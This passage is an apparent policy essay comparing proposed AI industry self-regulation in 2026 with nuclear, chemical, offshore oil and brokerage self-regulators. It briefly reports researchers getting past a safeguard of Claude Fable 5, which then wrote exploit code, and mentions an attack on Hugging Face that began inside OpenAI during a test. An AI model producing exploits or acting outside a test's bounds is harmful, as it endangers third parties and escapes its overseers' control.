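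### The Accord and the Federal Trade Commission

The White House Accord of September 2026 gives the government no such power. The National Law Review explains that it is not legally binding, imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". The document says near the end that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but this is hardly a threat, because it does not say that Congress or anyone else will do so if the companies break their promises.

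Some lawyers and commentators think the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also enforce the Accord. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which may include a developer that announces a safeguard and then fails to adopt it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks this could let the government punish companies that break their promises.

That is plausible for a promise with a date, such as hiring an external auditor by 31 December. It is much harder for a promise of "robust internal controls", because the Accord does not define "robust". Cato also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution, and what would happen to a new developer that never signed.

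The FTC's usual remedies are also slow. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order. And because the FTC would be enforcing the company's own statements, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less.

The FTC was already investigating AI developers when they signed the Accord. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation may affect the companies' behaviour because the FTC can demand internal documents that the Accord does not require anyone to hand over, although it is very unlikely to have started as a way to enforce the Accord.

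### How the government switched off Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government stopped two of the most capable AI models without any new law. The South African news site TechCentral reports that days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed them under export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight, presumably because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

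The order came after Amazon researchers got around one of Fable 5's safeguards in a test. Anthropic said they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic argued that less capable models from its rivals could do the same. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had followed no rules or protocol.

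TechCentral calls the order's legal basis a stretch, because the government applied a system built for physical goods to a service that runs on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic regained access by negotiating, so it remains unclear whether a court would have upheld the order.

The suspension seems to have encouraged self-regulation. About a month later, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed his standards body, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed it within a day. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before developers could sell it in the United States. TechCentral presents the plan as the industry's attempt to prevent another chaotic shutdown.

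That is the best evidence so far that AI developers organise in response to government power. But Hassabis had spent months discussing his idea with officials and rival companies, so he must have started before the suspension. His plan would also leave the government able to impose export controls. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became "inconvenient".

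The NRC's power over utilities was more predictable. A utility knew the conditions of its licence and could see which violations had led the NRC to close another company's plant. An AI developer that studied the Fable 5 case would learn that the government can act quickly, but not how to avoid such action.

### State laws and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the basis for a national law, because they share the same core requirements. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

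The California law makes self-regulation partly enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer still chooses most of what goes into the framework, but ignoring its own rules can put it in breach of state law. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not retaliate against employees who raise serious concerns.

The penalties are small. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated one. If OpenAI's revenue is close to the leaked $70 billion a year, the company takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes. A public lawsuit by a state attorney general would probably worry OpenAI more than the fine.

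The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model and order its developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $70 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion.

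The European Commission's powers are the closest to the NRC's that AI developers face. The Commission works from published rules and can act against one company without punishing the rest. Several American developers have also signed the EU's code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. They therefore know fairly well what is expected of them.

But the Commission's strongest sanction covers only the European market. It probably could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI during a test. A developer could also withhold its riskiest models from Europe and keep using them in the United States.

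### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

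A federal AI law is not likely soon, even with the new Democratic majorities. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump, who could veto any that passed, remains president until January 2029. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

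Some Republicans may cooperate on regulation. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, found support in both parties for requiring developers to manage the risks of their most advanced models, and even for mandatory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It deals with risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

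The two parties disagree most over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November, Trahan announced a version that would allow stricter state laws. That change makes the bill less attractive to companies that want a single national standard.

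Trump has tried to weaken the states by other means. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. But his own party has not reliably supported him on this. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

State politicians from both parties want to keep their power to regulate AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make developers publish safety protocols and report incidents. At a debate in December, he objected to a proposed three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, which makes further state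 laws more likely.

Congress can pressure developers even without passing a law. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon executives and demand documents, and Trump cannot veto a subpoena. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers have already promised investigations of AI companies, although some incoming chairs oppose a special AI committee because it would take over part of their work. A hearing can embarrass a chief executive, much as INPO's closed meetings do, but the committee members will know far less about AI than rival executives would.

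### Can Washington still make a credible threat?

In the Los Angeles Times, Victor doubted that the government could still intervene credibly, "no matter who occupies the White House". He wrote before the Accord and the elections, and did not explain the claim in detail. The claim has to be tested separately for new rules and for punishment.

Victor's pessimism about new rules is mostly justified until 2029. A company deciding how much to spend on safety in 2027 can reasonably expect Trump to block any federal law that the industry strongly opposes. After that, a Democratic president and Congress could pass such a law. AI companies invest in data centres they expect to use for years, so a law in 2029 is near enough to matter to them. His claim that it makes no difference who is president therefore seems too strong.

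He is wrong if he means that the government cannot punish a company. It took Fable 5 away from Anthropic's customers in one night, which is faster than the NRC ever dealt with Peach Bottom. But the punishment had no clear link to a standard that Anthropic could have met. Cato has a related complaint, that the Accord sets no limits on what the government may do to companies that fall short. It warns that officials could abuse this freedom and cites Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

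This comes close to the last situation in the table. If officials might suspend a model because its developer is out of favour, the developer will spend more on lobbyists than on safeguards. A published standard would help, especially if the government agreed to leave a developer alone while it met the standard and to act whenever it did not. The planned standards body could write the standard, but only the government can promise to act when a developer fails to meet it.

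### Why some developers ask for regulation

The utilities fought the NRC's training rule, whereas several AI developers say they want a federal law, though the developers disagree about how strong it should be. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The new agency would have the power to block unsafe models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would give the main role to an industry-funded body under government oversight.

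OpenAI proposed weaker regulation that month. Its proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before release, and large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. But the evaluators could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and could do so without penalty if the government missed its deadline. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

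A company may sincerely want a law because it would stop rivals from free riding on its precautions. Companies can also have less noble motives, such as cutting compliance costs. Suppose complying with many different state laws would cost a developer $200 million a year, and complying with a single federal law that replaced them would cost $80 million. The developer would save $120 million a year under the federal law, even if it did nothing for safety.

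Politicians can still put pressure on a company that wants a law by threatening it with a worse one. The developers' proposals suggest that they would most dislike conflicting state laws, an agency that could block releases without clear criteria, and another sudden suspension. Restrictions on data centres may be an even stronger threat, because voters are already passing them and no developer can train its next model without computing power.

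Developers also risk little by asking for regulation while a law is unlikely. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs. A developer could praise strong regulation in public and rely on the White House to prevent it. The developer's response to a bill that might pass would be better evidence of its intentions, particularly if the bill left strict state laws in force.

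### Does self-regulation delay law?

Critics fear that voluntary schemes give politicians an excuse to do nothing. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that a process limited to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something". In December, two months after Nvidia's chief executive signed the Accord, Elizabeth Warren, a senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told AP that his conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws.

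The nuclear industry's history partly supports this fear. Congress wanted the NRC to act on training by January 1984, but the binding rule came in April 1993, more than nine years late. The industry had lobbied for the delay, and it took a lawsuit to end it. Self-regulation also reduced what the public could learn. The campaign group Nukewatch, citing a 1991 report by Congress's audit office, says the NRC often chose not to publish a safety notice when INPO had already warned the utilities privately.

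Yet INPO's earlier work on training made the NRC's 1993 training rule easier to write. The NRC based the rule on the industry's methods and concluded that accredited programmes already complied. In 1991, the commissioners had rejected a more detailed version from their staff because it might disrupt training that was going well. Lochbaum, who criticised the NRC for taking so long to adopt the rule, judged that nuclear workers' training had become considerably broader and better than before Three Mile Island.

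*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes the same case for AI, arguing that self-regulation alone will probably not be enough for the most capable models, but that it can help build what formal regulation will need, such as standards and organisations able to check compliance. This has already happened with safety frameworks. The leading developers first published theirs voluntarily, so they already knew how to write them when California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in 2025.

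Congress shows less sign of this. It has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI since the White House commitments of July 2023. Those commitments may have weakened the case for a law, but disagreement over preemption and hostility to regulation would have made one difficult to pass anyway. The Accord's audits could give Congress a tested system to make compulsory, or the signatories could cite the audits as proof that no law is necessary.

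Legislators could make delay less likely by setting a deadline. In 1985, the NRC gave INPO two years and continued to inspect the results. Congress could pass a law whose requirements take effect in two years unless an independent agency finds that developers have met published standards on their own. Trump might veto that too, but a state could pass such a law without his approval. The wait would have to be much shorter than the nine years the nuclear industry got, since a developer may release several generations of models in two years.

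## What happened in industries that had only some of these conditions?

Other industries have set up bodies like INPO with some of the four conditions weak or missing, and most got weaker results. American chemical companies shared a damaged reputation but did not inspect one another, and their programme seems to have done more to protect their share prices than to cut their pollution. Oil companies put their safety body inside their lobbying organisation. Before the Fukushima accident, Japanese utilities ran much the same reactors as American ones and had peer review, but it had little force. American stockbrokers feel little peer pressure, but the law makes most of them join a self-regulator that can fine and expel them.

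### Chemicals: a shared reputation without inspectors

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The leak also damaged the reputations of Union Carbide's rivals, which had no part in it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In the industry's own polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

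The Canadian chemical industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association adopted in October 1989. Every member had to sign up to ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or by saving paper in its offices.

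Each chief executive signed a yearly report on the company's progress, which nobody from outside checked. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time of King and Lenox's study.

Chemical companies therefore had a strong shared reputation and some peer pressure, since their managers met often and could urge laggards to do better. But they had to rely on the laggards' own reports. They shared liability only in a crude form. The government could not tell which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a clean-up fee, whether they had been careful or careless. Government agencies regulated pollution, but none enforced the codes.

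### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of what American factories emit. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A facility's total emissions were

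*E* = Σ *w* × *e*,

where *e* is the number of pounds it released of each chemical and *w* is that chemical's weight. They based the weights on the size of accidental spill that a company must report. The threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of the former counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the latter.

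They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. If the programme worked, members should have improved on this measure faster than non-members.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly difference was about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' results. A stricter test, which allowed for lasting differences between companies that the data did not capture, also showed members improving more slowly, but that difference could have been due to chance. The stricter test was weak because it depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safest conclusion is that members did not improve faster than non-members.

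The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have made the easiest cuts already, or reported their emissions more fully.

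The companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than similar companies that didn't. The industry's bad reputation hurt large, well-known companies the most. Dirty companies benefited most from a respectable label, which they could get with little effort because there were no inspections.

King and Lenox studied routine pollution, although an accident had prompted Responsible Care. The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that members' plants had considerably fewer accidents than similar plants owned by non-members. In a companion study, they found that members did worse on pollution. The programme may therefore have helped prevent accidents that damaged the whole industry's reputation, while doing little about emissions that the public rarely noticed.

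### How the programme protected reputations

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much chemical companies' stocks lost when a rival had an accident. They found 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, and left out Bhopal as too extreme. For each accident, they calculated the five-day abnormal returns of other companies with chemical operations, much as researchers had done for utilities after Three Mile Island. Their sample contained 735 companies.

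Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value, or $3 million for a company worth $1 billion. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss rose to about 1.1 percent, or $11 million. After Responsible Care began, it fell to almost nothing.

After the programme began, an accident at a member company did less harm to the rest of the industry. But members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident, so free riders shared the benefit without contributing to it.

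The figure for the years before Bhopal is uncertain because only about 4 percent of the measurements come from that period, which suggests about four accidents. Congress also tightened the rules on chemical accidents in 1990, which may have reassured investors. But new rules should have reassured them about every company, and the improvement was concentrated in accidents at member companies. Barnett and King also checked whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the improvement, and found no good evidence that they did.

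They think the programme worked through openness. Members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials about the dangers and helped one another respond to emergencies. The association also spent millions of dollars on advertising.

A made-up example shows how this could protect an industry without making it safer. Suppose people near a plant think there is a 20 percent chance that the industry is careless. They also think a careless industry has a 40 percent chance of an accident in their area each year, and a careful one 10 percent. If an accident happens, they should raise their estimate of the chance that the industry is careless from 20 to 50 percent.

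If the plant's managers have persuaded its neighbours that even a careful industry has a 30 percent chance of an accident each year, the same accident should raise their estimate only to 25 percent. The plant is as dangerous as before, but its neighbours learn less from the accident and have less reason to turn against other companies.

Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, relying on shared reputation has a weakness. Companies inspect their rivals because a rival's accident would hurt them. A successful publicity campaign reduces that harm, which gives companies less reason to care how the worst members of their industry behave.

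### What outside audits changed

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, is Andrew King's own account of how the chemical industry responded to his research with Lenox. After some initial resistance, the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside auditors and created a way to discipline and help companies that fell short. King writes that later research "seems to suggest" that these changes had a positive effect. He cites his 2005 paper with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which found that participants had become more likely to use management systems that were reducing toxic chemicals.

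This is weaker evidence than the original study. King has a stake because he credits his own work with contributing to the reform. A company can also adopt a management system without outperforming its rivals. A convincing test would compare members with non-members before and after the audits began, as King and Lenox did for the programme's first years. Their study is still good evidence that a shared reputation, without inspection or penalties, did not make members cut pollution faster.

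### Offshore oil: the commission's case for an INPO

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began the largest oil spill in American waters. The national commission that investigated the disaster asked whether the oil industry should have its own INPO, and answered in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report.

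The commission saw several similarities with nuclear power. One company's disaster could hurt the whole industry, and the industry could afford good inspectors. The government could not match the companies' expertise, partly because it could not match their salaries. Nobody could drill without the government's permission, and because the oil belonged to the public, the government could make membership in a safety institute a condition of drilling.

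The commission also saw differences between the nuclear and oil industries. American reactors stay in one place and use a small number of designs, while drilling rigs move between sites and use technology that keeps changing. Oil companies range from global giants to small independent firms, and many would not want a rival's inspector to see their methods. They also feared antitrust lawsuits. But the commission did not treat the industry's fragmentation as ruling out self-regulation. It cited Rees's finding that before Three Mile Island each nuclear utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

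The commission insisted most firmly that the American Petroleum Institute (API) should not run the new body. API wrote many of the industry's technical standards, which the government often adopted as regulations, but it was also the industry's chief lobbyist. An industry representative told the commission that API's safety proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a standard that nearly every company could already meet. API had also spent years resisting a rule that would have required every offshore operator to have a complete safety management system.

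The liability rules gave oil companies little reason to watch one another. A company had to pay the full cost of cleaning up its own spill, but federal law normally capped its liability for other damages at $75 million. After the disaster, members of Congress proposed raising the cap to as much as $10 billion. The effort stalled when small operators said they could not afford the insurance. The industry also had no mutual insurer, like the nuclear utilities' NEIL, that could make membership of a safety body a condition of coverage.

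### What the oil industry built

API created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation, although the commission had wanted the new body to be separate. The center publishes safety guidance, collects data and accredits the firms that audit offshore companies. INPO sends teams from rival companies to grade reactors, but the center does not do this for rigs.

Membership in the center is voluntary, but BSEE, the government's offshore safety regulator, requires operators to have their safety management systems audited by accredited firms. By August 2022, there were five such firms, and the center's members accounted for about 75 percent of the hours worked offshore (World Oil, 2022).

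The center's first performance report was encouraging, but it is weak evidence of a lasting change because it covers one year and the figures come from the members. *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (Green, 2015), an article on API's website, notes that members had no deaths, no loss of control over a well and no spill of 10,000 gallons or more in the Gulf in 2013. The commission had counted 79 accidents in which companies lost control of a well in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. That is fewer than six a year across the whole industry, so some of the companies could have had a year without one even if nothing had changed.

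In May 2016, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* repeated the commission's call for an independent body that did no lobbying. It suggested separating the center from API and requiring companies working in the Gulf to join. The center's director, Charlie Williams, responded in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) that he would love everyone to be a member, but that nonmembers could already use its materials for free.

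Free materials spread good practice, but they can't make a company follow it. A committee of the National Academies concluded that audits "are not sufficient to improve safety" by themselves, because the operator has to spot the trends and correct the faults. The committee thought a truly independent internal audit could achieve more than an outside one, because it would make the company feel responsible for its own safety. Small companies often lack the staff for such an audit.

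According to the magazine Safety+Health, a later National Academies report found that offshore work had become safer since 2010, but saw "little evidence" that the industry was working together on safety culture. If both findings are right, self-regulation was probably not the main cause of the improvement. In the same period, the government had created a new safety regulator and made safety management systems compulsory. The US Chemical Safety Board still thought in 2016 that the regulator lacked the power to oversee companies properly, according to ISHN's *CSB* (2016).

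An older comparison also suggests that government matters. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. Differences in sea conditions and in how deaths were counted may explain part of the gap. The commission attributed it to differences in culture and regulation, because European regulators had long required companies to show how they would manage their risks.

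Oil companies did cooperate to prepare for the next blowout. Within three months of the explosion, four of the largest committed $1 billion to a joint company that would keep containment equipment ready. This kind of cooperation is much easier than peer review because rivals can share a ship or a well cap without letting anyone inspect their rigs. It may not last, though. After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the industry promised money for research on oil spills, but the commission found that companies soon forgot the promise.

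### Japan: similar reactors, weaker pressure

Japan's utilities used American reactor designs or closely related ones, so comparing them with American utilities holds the technology roughly constant. Japan also had only about ten nuclear operators, which should have discouraged free riding, yet peer review was weaker there than under INPO.

The Japanese industry organised in response to accidents, as the American one had. In September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction, and two of them died of radiation exposure. Nuclear companies set up a peer review network that December. In 2005, they merged it into the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, which they modelled partly on INPO. The institute could review plants and recommend changes, but it had little means of making utilities follow its recommendations.

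The utilities also belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. WANO sends teams from other countries to review plants and keeps their reports confidential. Before Fukushima, a plant could go about six years between reviews, and the reviews focused much more on how people ran the plant than on its design.

Neither body prevented utilities from hiding serious problems. In 1999, control rods slipped out of position at Hokuriku Electric's Shika plant and started an unplanned chain reaction, which the company concealed until 2007. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the largest utility, then disclosed that a similar event had happened at one of its Fukushima reactors in 1978. If TEPCO had reported it at the time, Hokuriku might have known what to guard against. INPO had set up its reporting system to prevent this kind of failure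 to share warnings.

Japan's regulator was also weak, and it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2000, a former General Electric inspector told the government that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. Officials gave his name to TEPCO and took two years to make the case public. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, General Electric engineers went to the NRC, and the agency shut the plant. Scandal could still hurt a Japanese utility once it became public. TEPCO's leaders resigned in 2002, and the company had to stop all 17 of its reactors for checks.

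Japanese utilities had no financial stake in one another's accidents. The law made each operator liable without limit for damage caused by its own reactors, a stricter rule than the American one, but did not require other operators to contribute. Claims from the Fukushima accident far exceeded what TEPCO could pay.

In March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company did not build defences against one, and it gave the regulator the estimate only four days before the disaster. An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company, the regulator and the government.

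Another utility, Tohoku Electric, had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above the sea, and the plant shut down safely although it was closer to the earthquake. A strong peer-review body might have asked why TEPCO accepted so much less protection, but it might also have missed the question, because INPO's inspections deal mainly with how people operate a plant and not with where it stands. The United States has not faced a comparable tsunami, so geography explains some of the difference between the two countries' records.

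### Japan after Fukushima

After the accident, Japan strengthened all the conditions at about the same time. In 2011, parliament created a fund through which every nuclear operator helps pay for compensation. The companies' regular contributions totaled about ¥163 billion a year, roughly two-thirds of it from utilities other than TEPCO. Unlike the American retrospective premium, this charge was introduced after the first accident it covered.

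In September 2012, an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the old regulator. Utilities needed its approval to restart their reactors, and no reactor in Japan ran from September 2013 to August 2015. Two months after the new regulator opened, the industry replaced its own institute with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, which follows INPO's model more closely and takes its concerns about a plant to the utilities' chief executives. WANO also shortened the usual gap between reviews to four years and began to examine how plants prepare for severe accidents.

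The new regulator has used its powers. In 2021, after finding serious security failures at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, it barred the company from moving nuclear fuel there, which in effect kept the plant shut. The ban lasted until December 2023. The industry's institute had existed for more than eight years when the ban began, but the failures are only weak evidence against the institute, since plant security is a marginal part of what peer reviewers examine.

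In Japan, a stronger regulator, shared costs, public anger and a new peer-review body all appeared within two years, so researchers cannot separate their effects. They have the same difficulty with the United States after 1979.

### The same American utilities, without INPO

The companies that produce coal ash are similar to those that run nuclear plants, but the technology is different. Coal-burning power plants produce large amounts of toxic ash, which many American utilities store wet behind earthen dams. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, opponents blocked regulation of this waste, the utilities offered a voluntary "Action Plan" instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008, a dam in eastern Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

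The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which also runs reactors and is a member of INPO. TVA faced demanding inspections of its nuclear plants while it managed its ash under a voluntary plan. One collapse doesn't prove that inspectors would have saved the dam, but it makes it harder to attribute INPO's success to something special about how electric utilities are managed.

### Stockbrokers: membership by law

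Demis Hassabis cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model for his AI standards body. Unlike INPO, which relies on pressure from peers, FINRA relies on law. Congress first allowed brokers to form a self-regulatory association in 1938, and since 1983 nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has had to belong to one. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when two older bodies merged, and it oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

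FINRA writes rules, examines firms and punishes violations. Its staff bring a case before a hearing panel, and the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and finally to a federal court. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, and it can bar an individual from the business. In 2021, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a record, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more.

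The SEC, a government agency, supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it can inspect FINRA and overturn its penalties. Members' fees pay for FINRA's work, but people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body with the power to close a business may therefore need a public agency to check its decisions.

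Peer pressure matters little among brokers. FINRA has thousands of members, too many for chief executives to embarrass each poor performer in a closed meeting, so it uses professional examiners. Brokers do share some liability, because they finance a separate fund that replaces customers' missing cash and securities, up to a limit, when a firm fails. After Bernard Madoff's fraud was exposed in December 2008, the fund replaced its flat fee of $150 a year with a charge of 0.25 percent of each firm's revenue. Honest firms paid more because of Madoff, but no firm could lower its rate by behaving better.

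FINRA's record is mixed. Its own 2009 review found that it had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's fraud of about $7 billion, although several people had warned it. The SEC missed Madoff's fraud for years despite repeated warnings, so government supervision did not guarantee competence either.

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public database to study misconduct among American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent of advisers had a misconduct record, and they were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but many soon found work at another firm in the industry. FINRA could bar repeat offenders but often let them keep working.

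This does not measure FINRA's effect, because no comparable group of American brokers operates without it. Outsiders could still find the weakness because FINRA publishes brokers' records. INPO's secrecy makes a similar study of reactors impossible.

Finance also had a voluntary supervision programme, which the SEC started in 2004 for the largest investment banks to cover a gap in the law. The programme largely left the banks to assess their own risks, and they badly misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". No industry body ran the programme, so it was not self-regulation in the same sense as FINRA, but it shows how little a supervisor can demand from a company that is free to leave.

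### The cases side by side

The ratings in the table are judgments based on the evidence above and, for INPO, on the evidence about American reactors.

| Case | Peer pressure | Shared liability | Shared reputation | Threat of regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors under INPO | Strong | Small at first, later reinforced by NEIL | Strong | Strong | Much better performance; INPO's part in it unknown |
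| US chemicals before outside audits | Some, based on companies' own reports | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Rivals lost less after accidents; members cut pollution no faster |
| US offshore oil after 2010 | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Safer work; little joint effort on safety culture |
| Japanese reactors before Fukushima | Weak | None | Strong | Weak | Concealed incidents, then three meltdowns |
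| Japanese reactors since 2012 | Stronger | Present | Strong | Strong | Stricter oversight; separate effects unknown |
| US coal ash before 2008 | Weak | None | Weak | Weak | Dam collapse |
| US stockbrokers under FINRA | Weak | Limited | Moderate | Strong | Regular penalties; many repeat offenders |
| US investment banks, 2004–2008 | None | None | Moderate | Weak | Programme abandoned as a failure |

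A shared reputation is not enough to make companies behave well. It did not lead members of Responsible Care to cut their pollution faster than other companies, or Japanese utilities to tell one another about their accidents. FINRA shows that a self-regulator can punish its members without much peer pressure if the law makes them join.

The cases cannot show how much each condition contributes. Four conditions have 16 possible combinations even if each is simply present or absent, and the table has only eight rows. The industries also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as how easily an outsider can measure harm. Outsiders can track pollution through yearly public records, but they may not learn that a reactor is dangerous until it has an accident, which could take decades.

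The separate effects of these conditions are also hard to identify because they weren't assigned at random. A disaster tends to frighten the public, prompt the regulator to act and lead rivals to cooperate, so the conditions usually strengthen and weaken together. Writers also choose famous failures and successes, and they may call a regulator weak because an accident happened in the industry it oversaw.

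Of these conditions, the threat of regulation is the most consistently associated with a good safety record. No body in the table has both a good safety record and a weak regulator. But the table also has no industry in which, without government pressure, companies inspected one another, shared the cost of accidents and feared for a common reputation, so whether self-regulation could succeed under those conditions remains untested.

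## What else did nuclear power have that AI development lacks?

American utilities in 1979 had advantages beyond the four conditions. Most of them did not compete with one another, they earned more when their reactors ran well, they had fairly reliable ways to tell a good plant from a bad one, and nobody could run a reactor in secret. These advantages probably made peer pressure and the threat of regulation more effective. AI developers partly share some of them, but they compete far harder than the utilities did.

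### What caution costs a company with rivals

In 1979, most American utilities were the only company that could sell electricity in their area, and a state commission set their prices. The commission worked out roughly how much revenue a utility needed:

revenue = running costs + depreciation + taxes + *r* × *B*

Here *B* is the money the utility had invested in plant and equipment, and *r* is the return the commission allowed on it. If a utility spent $50 million on safety equipment and *r* was 10 percent, it could charge its customers an extra $5 million in the first year, on top of depreciation and taxes.

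A utility still paid for some of its caution. It bore new costs until the next price review, and the commission could reject spending it thought wasteful. But the utility did not lose its customers. If Philadelphia Electric closed a reactor for three months, people in Philadelphia still bought their electricity from it, and the utility in Pittsburgh gained little.

Suppose instead that two companies compete, and each must decide whether to pause for safety. A pause costs a company *d* in delay and saves it *b* in expected accident losses. If only one company pauses, business worth *m* moves to its rival. When the rival pauses too, the company gets *b* − *d* by pausing and *m* by carrying on. When the rival carries on, the company gets *b* − *d* − *m* by pausing and nothing by carrying on. Either way, pausing pays only if

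*b* > *d* + *m*.

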